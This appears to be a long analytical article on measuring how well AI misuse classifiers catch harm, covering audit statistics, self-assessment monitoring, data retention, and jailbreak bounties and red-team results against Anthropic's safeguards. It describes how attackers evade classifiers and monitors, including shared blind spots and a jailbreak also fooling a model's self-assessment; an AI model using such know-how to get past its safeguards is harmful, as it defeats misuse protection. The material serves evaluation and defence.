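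Requests from people who misuse a model are often harder to classify than test examples. Tuzhykov found that the service's recall was 93.6% on overt cases and 88.2% on subtle ones. Recall also depended on which language model had written the examples. The service caught 93.6% of the harmful cases written by Claude and 89.5% of those written by Gemini, which together wrote almost the whole set. It caught 19 of the 28 written by a third model, Qwen, or 67.9%. Tuzhykov had planned to include messages written by people but ran out of time, so the service's recall on human writing remains unknown.

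Adding real attacks that an earlier classifier missed, as OpenAI did, makes a test more realistic. But developers can add only the missed attacks they have found. Attackers can also adapt their wording to the classifier being tested, whereas the examples in a test set are fixed.

Published test examples can end up in a classifier's training data, and its score may then partly reflect memorization. Two of the safety classifiers Hu tested were trained on data that overlapped with the test sets of the same name, so Hu reported those results separately. CeSIA keeps most of BELLS private to keep its examples out of training data, but outsiders can't check the labels in the private part.

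Results also go out of date quickly. Tuteliq released a new version during Tuzhykov's study. On the same cases, the new version caught 94.3% of harmful messages, up from 90.5%, but it also flagged 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.6%. A change in the software around the model probably caused the difference. Even with the same version, 3.2% of cases received different decisions across three runs. A recall figure should therefore come with the version, the date and the variation between runs.

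Most test sets also consist of single messages or short exchanges. Hu's examples are all in English, and none requires following a long conversation. SITO includes some conversations, on which the service's recall was 87.7%, compared with 92.7% on single messages. But the service received each conversation whole, so the test doesn't show how early it would have detected the harm. OpenAI expects that someone trying to build a biological weapon would need to use a model for weeks or months. Testing whether a classifier can detect such an attempt would require sequences of requests spread over many sessions, including some sequences in which every request looks harmless on its own.

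## Estimating missed harm in live traffic

The harm a classifier misses is in the traffic it didn't flag, which normally nobody has judged. In the running example, reviewers can find the 90 caught sessions by reading 5,090 flagged ones. The ten missed sessions are among 994,910 unflagged ones, or about one in 99,500. Labelled test sets avoid this problem, but a provider that wants to know its classifier's recall on real misuse has to estimate how many harmful sessions the classifier missed.

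### Reading a random sample

The simplest method is to draw an audit sample of unflagged sessions at random and have people judge them. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 and find no harm. To see how much this proves, let *q* be the share of unflagged sessions that are harmful. The chance that one random session is harmless is 1 − *q*, so the chance that all *n* sessions in the sample are harmless is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *q* at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

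(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is almost exactly −*q*, so

*q* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The 3,800 cases in the section on labelled test sets come from a slightly stricter, two-sided interval.)

With 3,000 clean sessions, the limit is 0.1%, or about 1,000 harmful sessions per million. That is ten times the total number of harmful sessions in the example and a hundred times the number the classifier missed. Since the classifier caught 90 harmful sessions, the audit shows only that its recall is at least 90 / (90 + 995), or about 8%.

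The clean result was also almost guaranteed. A sample of 3,000 contains 0.03 missed sessions on average, so 97% of such audits would find nothing. Even a classifier that caught only ten of the 100 harmful sessions would pass this audit about three times in four. If reviewers did find a missed session, the provider would estimate that it had missed 332, because each sampled session represents about 332 sessions. The estimate is correct when averaged over many audits, but any single audit gives either zero or at least 33 times the true number.

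To show that recall is at least 80%, the provider would have to show that the classifier missed no more than 22 sessions. By the rule of three, that takes about 130,000 clean sessions, or nearly 11,000 hours of reading at five minutes each. A sample that large would probably include at least one of the ten missed sessions, which would raise the upper limit on missed sessions, so the provider would need to read even more.

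These limits assume that reviewers recognise all the harm they see. If they recognise only three-quarters of it, the limit from 3,000 clean sessions rises from 0.1% to 0.13%. Mistaking harmless sessions for harmful ones distorts the estimate more, as it did in the review of flagged sessions. If reviewers made this mistake in one of every 1,000 harmless sessions, the provider would conclude that it had missed about 1,000 harmful ones.

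Random audits work much better when the classifier targets a topic. In the first section's example of a blocked topic, the classifier caught 2,090 sessions and missed 410. A random sample of 30,000 unflagged sessions would contain about 12 of those misses. From that count, auditors could estimate that the classifier missed roughly 200 to 700 sessions in total, which means a recall between 75% and 91%. That estimate is accurate enough to be useful. A language model could do much of the reading, because a session's topic is usually clear from its text.

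The sample also has to cover traffic that no classifier screened, such as the roughly 133 million contractor exchanges described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### What social platforms can measure

Social platforms also rely on random samples. The Pinterest system that Dobi and colleagues describe draws a new sample of views every day, and its prevalence figure covers what users still saw after the platform removed what it caught. In the running example, the equivalent is the share of unflagged sessions that are harmful, about 0.001%.

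Platforms can measure this figure because violations are much more common on platforms than missed harm is in unflagged AI sessions. If 0.1% of views are of violating content, a sample of 100,000 views contains about 100 violations, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.08% to 0.12%. A sample of 100,000 unflagged AI sessions would contain one missed harmful session.

Labelling with a language model makes large samples affordable, but the model's false positives distort the count even more here than at Pinterest. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that sample would produce 100 false positives and only one true positive.

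Sampling by views also suits platforms because a harmful post does more harm when more people see it. An AI session usually has one reader, and its harm depends on what that person does next. One session that helps someone grow a pathogen could matter more than thousands of clumsy scam emails. A single prevalence figure for all misuse would count almost entirely scams, so a provider needs separate estimates for the most severe categories, which also have the fewest cases in the samples.

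### Sampling where misses are more likely

A provider can find more missed harm by reading the unflagged sessions that look most suspicious. The classifier has already given every session a score, and sessions just below the threshold are more likely to be harmful than those near zero. Reading only these would overstate the share of traffic that is harmful, so the provider has to correct for how it chose them. In a weighted audit, each find counts as the inverse of its chance of selection:

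estimated misses = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over the harmful sessions found.

A harmful session that had a one in ten chance of being sampled therefore counts as ten. The estimate is right on average if reviewers judge correctly and every unflagged session has some chance of selection. A provider that never reads low-scoring sessions can't estimate how many of them are harmful.

In the first section, lowering the threshold caught five more harmful sessions and flagged about 15,000 more harmless ones. The roughly 15,000 sessions just below the original threshold therefore contain half of the ten misses. Suppose reviewers split their 3,000 readings evenly between this group and everything else.

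| Unflagged sessions | Number | Harm missed | Reviewed | Each find counts as | 95% upper limit if reviewers find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 15,000 | 5 | 1,500 | 10 | 30 |
| All others | 979,910 | 5 | 1,500 | 653 | 1,960 |

This audit has a 41% chance of finding at least one missed session, compared with 3% for the simple random sample. But the upper limit on the total number of missed sessions rises from about 1,000 to about 1,960, because only half as many readings cover the low-scoring sessions, which make up 98% of the unflagged traffic.

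The weighted audit doesn't reduce the typical error of the estimate either. The estimate's variance is the sum of (1 / chance of selection − 1) over all missed sessions. For the simple random sample, this is 10 × 331 ≈ 3,310, which gives a standard deviation of about 57 sessions. For the weighted audit, it is also about 3,310 (5 × 9 + 5 × 652). Nearly all of the weighted audit's variance comes from the five low-scoring misses, since finding even one of them would add 653 to the estimate. The best possible division of the readings, with about 330 in the group near the threshold and 2,670 in the rest, would reduce the standard deviation only to 45.

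Reading every session just below the threshold would establish how many misses those sessions contain, but it would not change the upper limit on misses in the lower-scoring sessions. Well-disguised requests end up there, and the audit does not distinguish them from ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or homework help.

Reviewers can improve their chance of finding disguised harm by using other evidence to choose which sessions to read. For example, they could read more sessions from accounts that rephrased a request several times after a block, or from accounts linked to a banned user. The weights still keep the estimate correct on average.

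A provider can use a weighted audit to learn what a lower threshold would catch, even when the audit can't estimate total recall precisely. If reviewers read all 15,000 sessions just below the threshold and found five harmful ones, the provider would know before lowering it that the change would catch five more harmful sessions and add nearly 15,000 false alarms.

### Checking against a stronger classifier

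A reference classifier is a stronger, more expensive classifier whose verdicts serve as the standard for evaluating a cheaper one. It can process millions of sessions, far more than the thousands people can read. Anthropic used one to evaluate self-assessment, the monitoring layer in which Claude judges the conversation it has just had.

After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude's assessment covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also includes a priority score and a one-sentence explanation.

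Self-assessment needs little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation. *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, reports that each check uses about ten extra tokens, or short pieces of text. That increases total computing by less than 2%, compared with about 24% for an earlier Anthropic safeguard.

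At that cost, the provider can check nearly all its traffic instead of a sample. Suppose self-assessment catches five of the ten harmful sessions that the classifier in the example missed and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would read about 9,950 flagged sessions to find those five, compared with about half a million if they picked randomly from the sessions the classifier didn't flag.

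On Fable 5, at the 1% false-positive rate mentioned earlier, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. A prompted classifier is a language model that follows written instructions for judging conversations. The two methods therefore disagreed mostly about less serious cases.

Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* correctly describes the 78% as agreement between self-assessment and a classifier that uses more computing. Prothom Alo describes it as the share of harmful conversations that self-assessment detected, which would make it recall. Agreement and recall can differ widely because that classifier also makes mistakes.

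Suppose there are 100 harmful conversations. The reference classifier flags 80 of them, along with 20 harmless ones. The cheaper classifier flags 78 of the 100 conversations that the reference classifier flagged, so agreement is 78%, but its recall could be anywhere from 58% to 98%. Recall is 58% if those 78 include all 20 harmless conversations and the cheaper classifier also misses the 20 harmful conversations that the reference classifier missed. Recall is 98% if all 78 are harmful and the cheaper classifier also catches the 20 that the reference classifier missed.

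In the second case, the comparison would count the 20 extra catches as false positives, because the reference classifier had passed them. Reviewing disagreements can correct this. Suppose the reference classifier flags 5,000 of a million conversations. A cheaper classifier with self-assessment's error rates would flag about 9,950 conversations that the reference classifier had passed. If reviewers read a random 500 of those and confirmed ten as harmful, the provider could estimate that the reference classifier had missed about 200 harmful conversations that the cheaper one caught. The estimate would still leave out harmful conversations that both classifiers passed.

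The 78% also covers more than successful misuse. It can include conversations in which Claude refused a harmful request, and the "potentially harmful" category includes possible violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which covers much more than weapons and cyberattacks. The figure for one rare and severe kind of harm could be higher or lower.

In another test, researchers removed examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, and self-assessment still detected 90% of such cases, according to Prothom Alo. This suggests that the model can apply its general knowledge of harm to categories that the training left out. But Claude has surely read about fraud and cyberattacks elsewhere, so a truly new kind of misuse could be harder to detect. The 90% also can't be compared directly with the 78%, because the cases were different.

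Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. In August alone, according to Prothom Alo, it detected more than 100,000 instances related to child sexual abuse that were linked to a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities.

Discoveries like these prove that the other safeguards missed serious harm, which no agreement figure could prove. They also show how much harm a random audit can overlook. If 100,000 of a billion conversations were harmful, a random sample of 3,000 would have only a 26% chance of including one. But recall can't be calculated from these discoveries, because nobody knows how much similar misuse self-assessment missed.

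Deliberate evasion is the hardest case for a model that judges itself. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a jailbreak that persuades the model to help may also persuade it that the conversation was harmless. A small separate classifier understands less of the conversation, but the attacker's prompt was not written to persuade it. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harmful activity, especially when users try to evade Anthropic's safeguards.

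### Comparing what two detectors find

If two detectors search the same traffic, the overlap between their finds can be used to estimate how much harm both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose the provider adds a new detector to the running example. Reviewers confirm 80 harmful sessions among the new detector's flags and 90 among the original classifier's, and 72 sessions are in both groups. The original classifier therefore caught 72 of the new detector's 80 finds, or 90%. If the two detectors work independently, the original classifier should also have caught 90% of all harmful sessions. Since it caught 90, there must be 100. The general formula is

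estimated total = (first detector's finds × second detector's finds) / shared finds,

or 80 × 90 / 72 = 100. The new detector's recall is then 80%, and the original's is 90%. Together they found 98 different sessions, so the provider would estimate that only two had escaped both.

This method avoids reading 130,000 sessions, but it is valid only if the two detectors catch harmful sessions independently of each other. Suppose there are 50 more harmful sessions, all disguised so that neither detector can recognise them. The counts of 80, 90 and 72 would not change, so the estimate would still be 100 when the true total is 150. The new detector's true recall would be 53%, and the original's would be 60%. The usual 95% interval for the estimate, about 98 to 103, would exclude the true total because it allows only for chance, not for harm that neither detector can recognise.

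The estimate can be too low even when both detectors catch some of the cases that are hard to detect. Suppose 100 harmful sessions are obvious and 100 are disguised, and each of two detectors catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the disguised ones. Each finds 110 sessions, and they share about 85, mostly obvious ones. The formula gives a total of about 142 instead of 200, so each detector's estimated recall is 77%, while its actual recall is 55%.

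Safety classifiers are likely to share blind spots like these, since they often read the same text and learn from similar examples. Training one detector on what the other finds, as Anthropic has done with self-assessment, improves the classifiers but also makes them more alike. If the provider wants to estimate misses from the overlap, it should do so before retraining either detector on the results.

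A better pair of detectors would rely on different evidence. One could read the text while the other looks for unusual account activity, such as many accounts paying with the same card. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that stolen credentials call for this second kind of evidence because each request can look ordinary, and the misuse shows up only in the account's behaviour over time.

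Such different detectors can make the estimate too high, though. If text reveals some kinds of misuse and account activity reveals others, the two detectors will find few of the same sessions. If they have 60 sessions in common instead of 72, the formula estimates 120 harmful sessions, even if the detectors together found all 110 that exist. Estimating each type of misuse separately reduces this error, as long as both detectors can find some cases of each type.

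### Incidents and reports from outside

Victims, police and other companies sometimes discover misuse that the provider's own systems missed. For each confirmed incident, the provider can look up the sessions involved and check whether its classifier flagged them. Suppose outside reports identify 20 harmful sessions and the classifier had flagged 12 of them. Its recall on these sessions is 60%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 78%. This would be strong evidence that the classifier has lower recall on reported incidents than the 90% in the example.

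The interval assumes that the 20 cases are independent. If all 20 sessions came from one attacker, they would mostly show how the classifier handled that attacker. The provider also has to leave out any incident it discovered because the classifier flagged it. Including those incidents would push the measured recall towards 100%, however much the classifier missed.

Outside reports are biased too, because they include only misuse that somebody noticed. A cyberattack leaves victims who may call in investigators, whereas someone who learns to make a toxin may go unnoticed for years. Providers will hopefully have no biological weapons incidents to check, but without any they can't measure recall this way.

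Published threat reports can show how misuse gets past safeguards, but not how common it is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says that Anthropic used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards. The company chose the most notable and novel cases, so their number can't be used to estimate the prevalence of misuse.

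Only one of the published cases, an illicit distillation operation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This does not show that Fable 5's classifiers stopped all other misuse, because Fable 5 was available for only part of the period and the report could not include undetected misuse.

The cases also show why auditors sometimes need to look beyond single sessions. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes one operation in the report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. The attackers divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A reviewer who read only one session might see nothing wrong. An audit that sampled whole accounts could catch the pattern, but each account would take much longer to read than a single session.

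### What audits cost in privacy

Except for tests that run immediately, all of these methods require the provider to keep conversations, and several require people to read them. The random audit is the most intrusive relative to what it finds. In the example, reviewers would read 3,000 private sessions, almost certainly all harmless, to learn only that recall is at least 8%. A reference classifier reduces human reading, but it still has to process the text.

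Many businesses had used Claude under zero data retention, in which the provider analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for all traffic to Fable 5 and its other Mythos-class models, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Anthropic said the data would help it defend against attacks spread over many requests. It promised to use the data only for safety, to log every time a person accessed it and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

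The argument for keeping data is strong when an attack spans several sessions or accounts, because a system that deletes each conversation immediately can't connect the conversations later. The argument for keeping it for 30 days in particular is weaker. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says it needs the data for "a meaningful period of time" but doesn't claim that this has to be 30 days. If an attacker worked one day a month, a 30-day window would rarely hold more than one day of their activity.

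A 30-day retention limit also makes outside reports harder to use. If police report an incident 45 days after it happened, the provider can no longer check ordinary conversations from that time. Business Today reports that Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation, so the harmful conversations most likely to be deleted are the ones that safeguards missed, which the provider most needs to study. If the provider kept each session's classifier score longer than its text, it could later check whether it had flagged a reported session, with less loss of privacy than if it kept the text too.

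Business customers objected to the rule because keeping data with Anthropic would have required them to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and meet internal rules on sensitive material. Anthropic had predicted in a company report that the policy would "be unpopular" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic did not extend the rule to its latest Opus model.

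In November 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the business system mentioned earlier. Businesses still have to keep their Mythos and Fable traffic for 30 days, but they can store it in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. When it finds something, it sends the customer an alert with details of the conversations involved, and sends Anthropic an alert without access to them. The customer's security team reviews the flagged conversations and reports back. Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* reported that the June rule still applied to customers outside this business programme when Anthropic announced the change in September.

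This arrangement lets Anthropic learn whether an alert was correct without reading a customer's files. Estimating misses is harder, because the review starts from flagged conversations and misses are in the unflagged ones. Customers could audit a few unflagged sessions themselves and report only the counts, so no conversation would have to leave the company it belonged to. If 100 customers each read 300 random sessions and found no harm, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.01% on the combined rate of missed harm, assuming the customers had similar amounts of traffic. That is a tenth of the limit from 3,000 sessions, but it would still allow 100 misses per million sessions, as many as all the harm in the example.

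With zero data retention, a provider can't go back to old conversations after it learns of a new attack. It could still run a reference classifier on a random sample before deleting the text and keep only the totals, but nobody could later check whether the reference classifier was right. OpenAI offers zero retention to eligible customers, even on its most advanced models. It is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company while its models process them.

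## Resistance to deliberate evasion and the severity of what gets through

An attacker can choose what to send, see what gets blocked and try again, so averages over ordinary users don't describe an attacker's chances. Suppose a harmful request has a 1% chance of getting past a classifier. If someone makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

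Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same prompt repeatedly may keep producing the same verdict, in which case 100 attempts are little better than one. But if one method in 100 always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is 1%, yet someone who tries all 100 methods is certain to succeed. Attackers also learn from each block and share what works. Once someone publishes a working method, the next person may need only one attempt.

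Bans reduce the number of attempts. With *s* for the chance that an attempt succeeds and *b* for the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban, an attacker with one account eventually succeeds with probability

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

If *s* is 1%, this is 17% when *b* is 5% and 2% when *b* is 50%. An attacker who can open ten accounts gets ten chances, which raises the figures to 84% and 18%. Bans therefore work much better when accounts are hard to replace.

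Providers can't simply ban everyone who triggers a classifier. In the running example, a ban after 5% of flags would affect about 250 harmless sessions and only four or five harmful ones. Repeated flags on one account are better evidence, but Famulare, the disease modeller whose harmless sessions almost all triggered Fable 5's safeguards, would have looked like a persistent attacker.

Detection can still help after a classifier has failed. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that someone trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If later monitoring has a 5% chance of detecting each harmful answer, someone who needs 50 answers has only an 8% chance of getting them all undetected, while someone who needs two has a 90% chance. These figures again assume independence, but a prompt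 that evades the classifier may also evade the monitoring, as can happen with self-assessment.

### Measures of resistance

The attack success rate is the share of a fixed set of attacks that get past the safeguards. Developers can use it to compare versions of a classifier, because every version faces the same attacks. Before releasing its 2025 classifiers, Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions to produce 10,000 test cases. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of them.

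Training can make a classifier much better at blocking a fixed set of attacks. In another test, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date, generated variations on the older ones and trained a classifier on the variations. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

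Splitting the prompts by date made the test more realistic, since the classifier had not trained on the newer attacks. But the attackers wrote them to beat an older classifier, not the retrained one.

Effort to first success measures how many hours, queries or dollars someone spends before finding an attack that works. It reflects retrying and learning, which a fixed test set leaves out, but it depends heavily on who does the testing.

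Breadth is the number of different harmful requests that one method unlocks. A universal jailbreak works on most or all of the requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* focuses on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need help with many steps and couldn't check whether the answers were right. A method that unlocks one answer in ten wouldn't give that person enough help to complete the steps.

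A classifier can do well on one of these measures and less well on another. An earlier Anthropic system resisted thousands of hours of red-teaming without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, but it failed to block about 7% of a set of attacks that had extracted detailed answers from an early version. Each of those attacks may have worked on only a few questions.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

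Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 people, counted 183 of them as active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as universal only if it got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

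No participant managed this in an estimated 3,000 hours or more. When only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's were counted, no participant got more than six. Participants did extract some harmful information, so the classifiers succeeded in limiting its range.

One participant initially appeared to have succeeded, but Anthropic found that a software error had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count this as a universal jailbreak because the classifier itself had worked. A real attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed, and Anthropic later said it would treat jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

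This prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built an improved version and tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. About 440 prompts still worked, and an attacker with the whole set would need to find only one of them.

The improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it, but the classifiers may still have caused extra refusals. If the true increase was 0.38 points, there would be 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations.

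The 3,000 hours of red-teaming and the fall to 4.4% therefore come from tests of different systems. Nobody had shown that the practical version could resist people who adapted to it, so in February 2025 Anthropic put a model guarded by classifiers online for a week and challenged the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons.

Nobody got all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one participant's method a universal jailbreak and another's a borderline case. The other two also got detailed answers, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

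About 340 people got past at least the first question, and they spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. According to Anthropic, the four who finished each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. After answering seven questions, they needed at least three more hours for the eighth, so even a broad method left some work to do.

The answers participants got were usually less detailed than an unguarded model's. Anthropic scored each answer against a checklist of relevant details. Averaged over the eight questions, successful answers scored about 4.8, compared with 7.0 for an unguarded model. The gap probably overstates how much the jailbreaks weakened the model, since many participants moved on as soon as they passed a question.

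The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader when an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result on a second run. Most users reran the grader. But when a test has only a few successes among hundreds of thousands of attempts, even rare grading errors could change the result, so testers should check near misses by hand.

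### The second generation

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs by asking red-teamers to find one method that would get a model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Refusals on real traffic |
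|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Four attacks on the first design and one on the exchange classifier drew answers to all eight questions. The attacks on the first design took an average of 27 hours each, and the one on the exchange classifier took 100. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, no one got the final system to answer all eight. Its single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

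One vulnerability is too few to show that the final system is the most resistant. If it were only as good as the first design, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as good as the two-stage cascade, they would find one or none about half the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the prize structure between some of the tests.

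The rate per query also depends on how many hopeless queries red-teamers send. If they sent twice as many, the rate would halve even though the classifier was no stronger. A rate per hour would have a similar problem, since an hour from a beginner counts as much as one from an expert. The number of successful attacks and the time each took are more informative than either rate.

These tests also don't show how low refusals can go at a given level of resistance. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is only about a third compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade refused less traffic than the final system. The final system's clearest advantage is that it needs about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier.

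Evading a classifier can also make the model worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion methods to Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other. An attacker who evaded the classifier with the second method would therefore have a much weaker model. The difference between the methods is worrying, though, because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

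### Fable 5's launch tests

Fable 5's classifiers have a harder task than earlier ones because they also cover cybersecurity, where many attackers hope to make money. At launch, Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The outside red-teamers it hired had also found none that worked on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had "made progress towards one" in a brief initial test.

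*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi's summary of Anthropic's system card, gives a more detailed account. AISI took a few hours to get an answer to a single offensive cybersecurity request and two days to extend its method to agent tasks with many steps. According to the summary, the target was Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so it's unclear exactly which defences AISI had to get past.

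Other outside testers had less success. According to thezvi, Trajectory Labs succeeded on individual tasks but found no general method, while 10a Labs and ALICE failed completely. The security company Gray Swan received 2,000 private submissions against Fable 5 and ran a public contest against similar classifiers on Opus 4.8, but neither produced a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic also gave an automated attacker 400 turns to get Fable 5's help with a short offensive cybersecurity task. The attacker could restart or go back whenever a classifier blocked it. This tests how well the safeguards withstand persistence. A safeguard that failed independently on one turn in 1,000 would have about a one-in-three chance of failing at least once in 400 turns. If it failed on one turn in 100, the chance would be 98%.

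Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than Anthropic's previous generally available models, but the attacker sometimes succeeded. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic describes them as unrepresentative of real cyber operations. Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. The simple tasks are useful for comparing models because attacks on them sometimes succeed, but the realistic tasks are closer to what Anthropic wants to prevent.

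Anthropic also reported two perfect results that have less bearing on determined attackers. In one test, Fable 5's classifiers prevented any progress on a set of cyber tasks, but nobody was trying to evade them. In another, an outside partner sent harmful requests one at a time, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. The second test shows that copying a well-known jailbreak would probably fail, but it didn't test newly developed ones.

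### What finding nothing shows

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant rate per hour. If they find none in 1,000 hours, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. Five people working full time would put in 333 hours in less than two weeks. The bounty result therefore rules out a classifier that such testers could usually break in a day or two, but not one that a small, determined group could break in a month.

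Even this limit overstates the classifier's resistance if attackers' skill varies widely. Participants in the 2025 public challenge spent an average of 11 hours, while the four who finished needed at least 33. Most of the 3,700 hours therefore came from people who stopped long before they were likely to succeed. Anthropic could have collected many more such hours and still learned little about what an expert could do in 50 hours.

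The number of testers matters for the same reason. A small bounty can find nothing because the people who could have succeeded weren't invited. If only 20 of that challenge's 339 serious participants had taken part, chosen at random, there would have been a 78% chance that the group included none of the four who finished, and a 94% chance that it lacked the one who found the universal jailbreak.

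Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in their bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but that experts working outside the programme found several. Those experts needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Money also affects who takes part and what they report. In 2025, Anthropic paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or $520 an hour for someone who needed 50 hours. That is good pay for an honest researcher, but a criminal who expects to earn more from a cyberattack has no financial reason to report the jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledges that the bounty would be less effective if jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere, and it pays outside firms to watch black markets for signs of this.

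A failed search for a universal jailbreak is valuable evidence when the testers are skilled, have plenty of time and would earn a lot by succeeding. To let others judge that, a provider should publish the number of testers, how the hours were divided among them and how much access and feedback they had. It should also report partial successes, because "no universal jailbreak" could mean that testers got no harmful answers or that they got five out of eight.

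### How long specialists take

Tests by specialists suggest that universal jailbreaks usually exist, even when a bounty doesn't find them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found one for every system it tested. The institute therefore compares systems by how long its experts needed to find one.

One comparison tested two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier one into answering questions about biological misuse, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The later one took over seven hours and required a new method. The institute expects a beginner would need far longer.

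The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) adds a more recent time for OpenAI's newest chatbot. The table shows these times and those for Mythos 5.

| Target | What AISI's testers obtained | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2024–2025 | Answers on biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| A leading model released six months later | Answers on biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
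| OpenAI's newest chatbot in May 2026 | Hacking tips | About 6 hours |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | An answer to one offensive cybersecurity request | A few hours |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Help with agent tasks of many steps | 2 days |

These times can't be used to rank the companies, because the testers had different goals. The last two rows show how much breadth matters, since the same team needed a few hours to get one answer but two days to get help with longer work. Reporting only that a model "fell in a few hours" would be misleading about the second result.

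Protection also varies between topics on the same model. In a talk summarised in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the head of AISI's red team gave jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company that publishes only its biology result may therefore give customers too much confidence in its other safeguards.

More capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack among models in a public contest on AI agent security. It attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a new model will resist attacks as well as its predecessor did, even if it does better on every other test.

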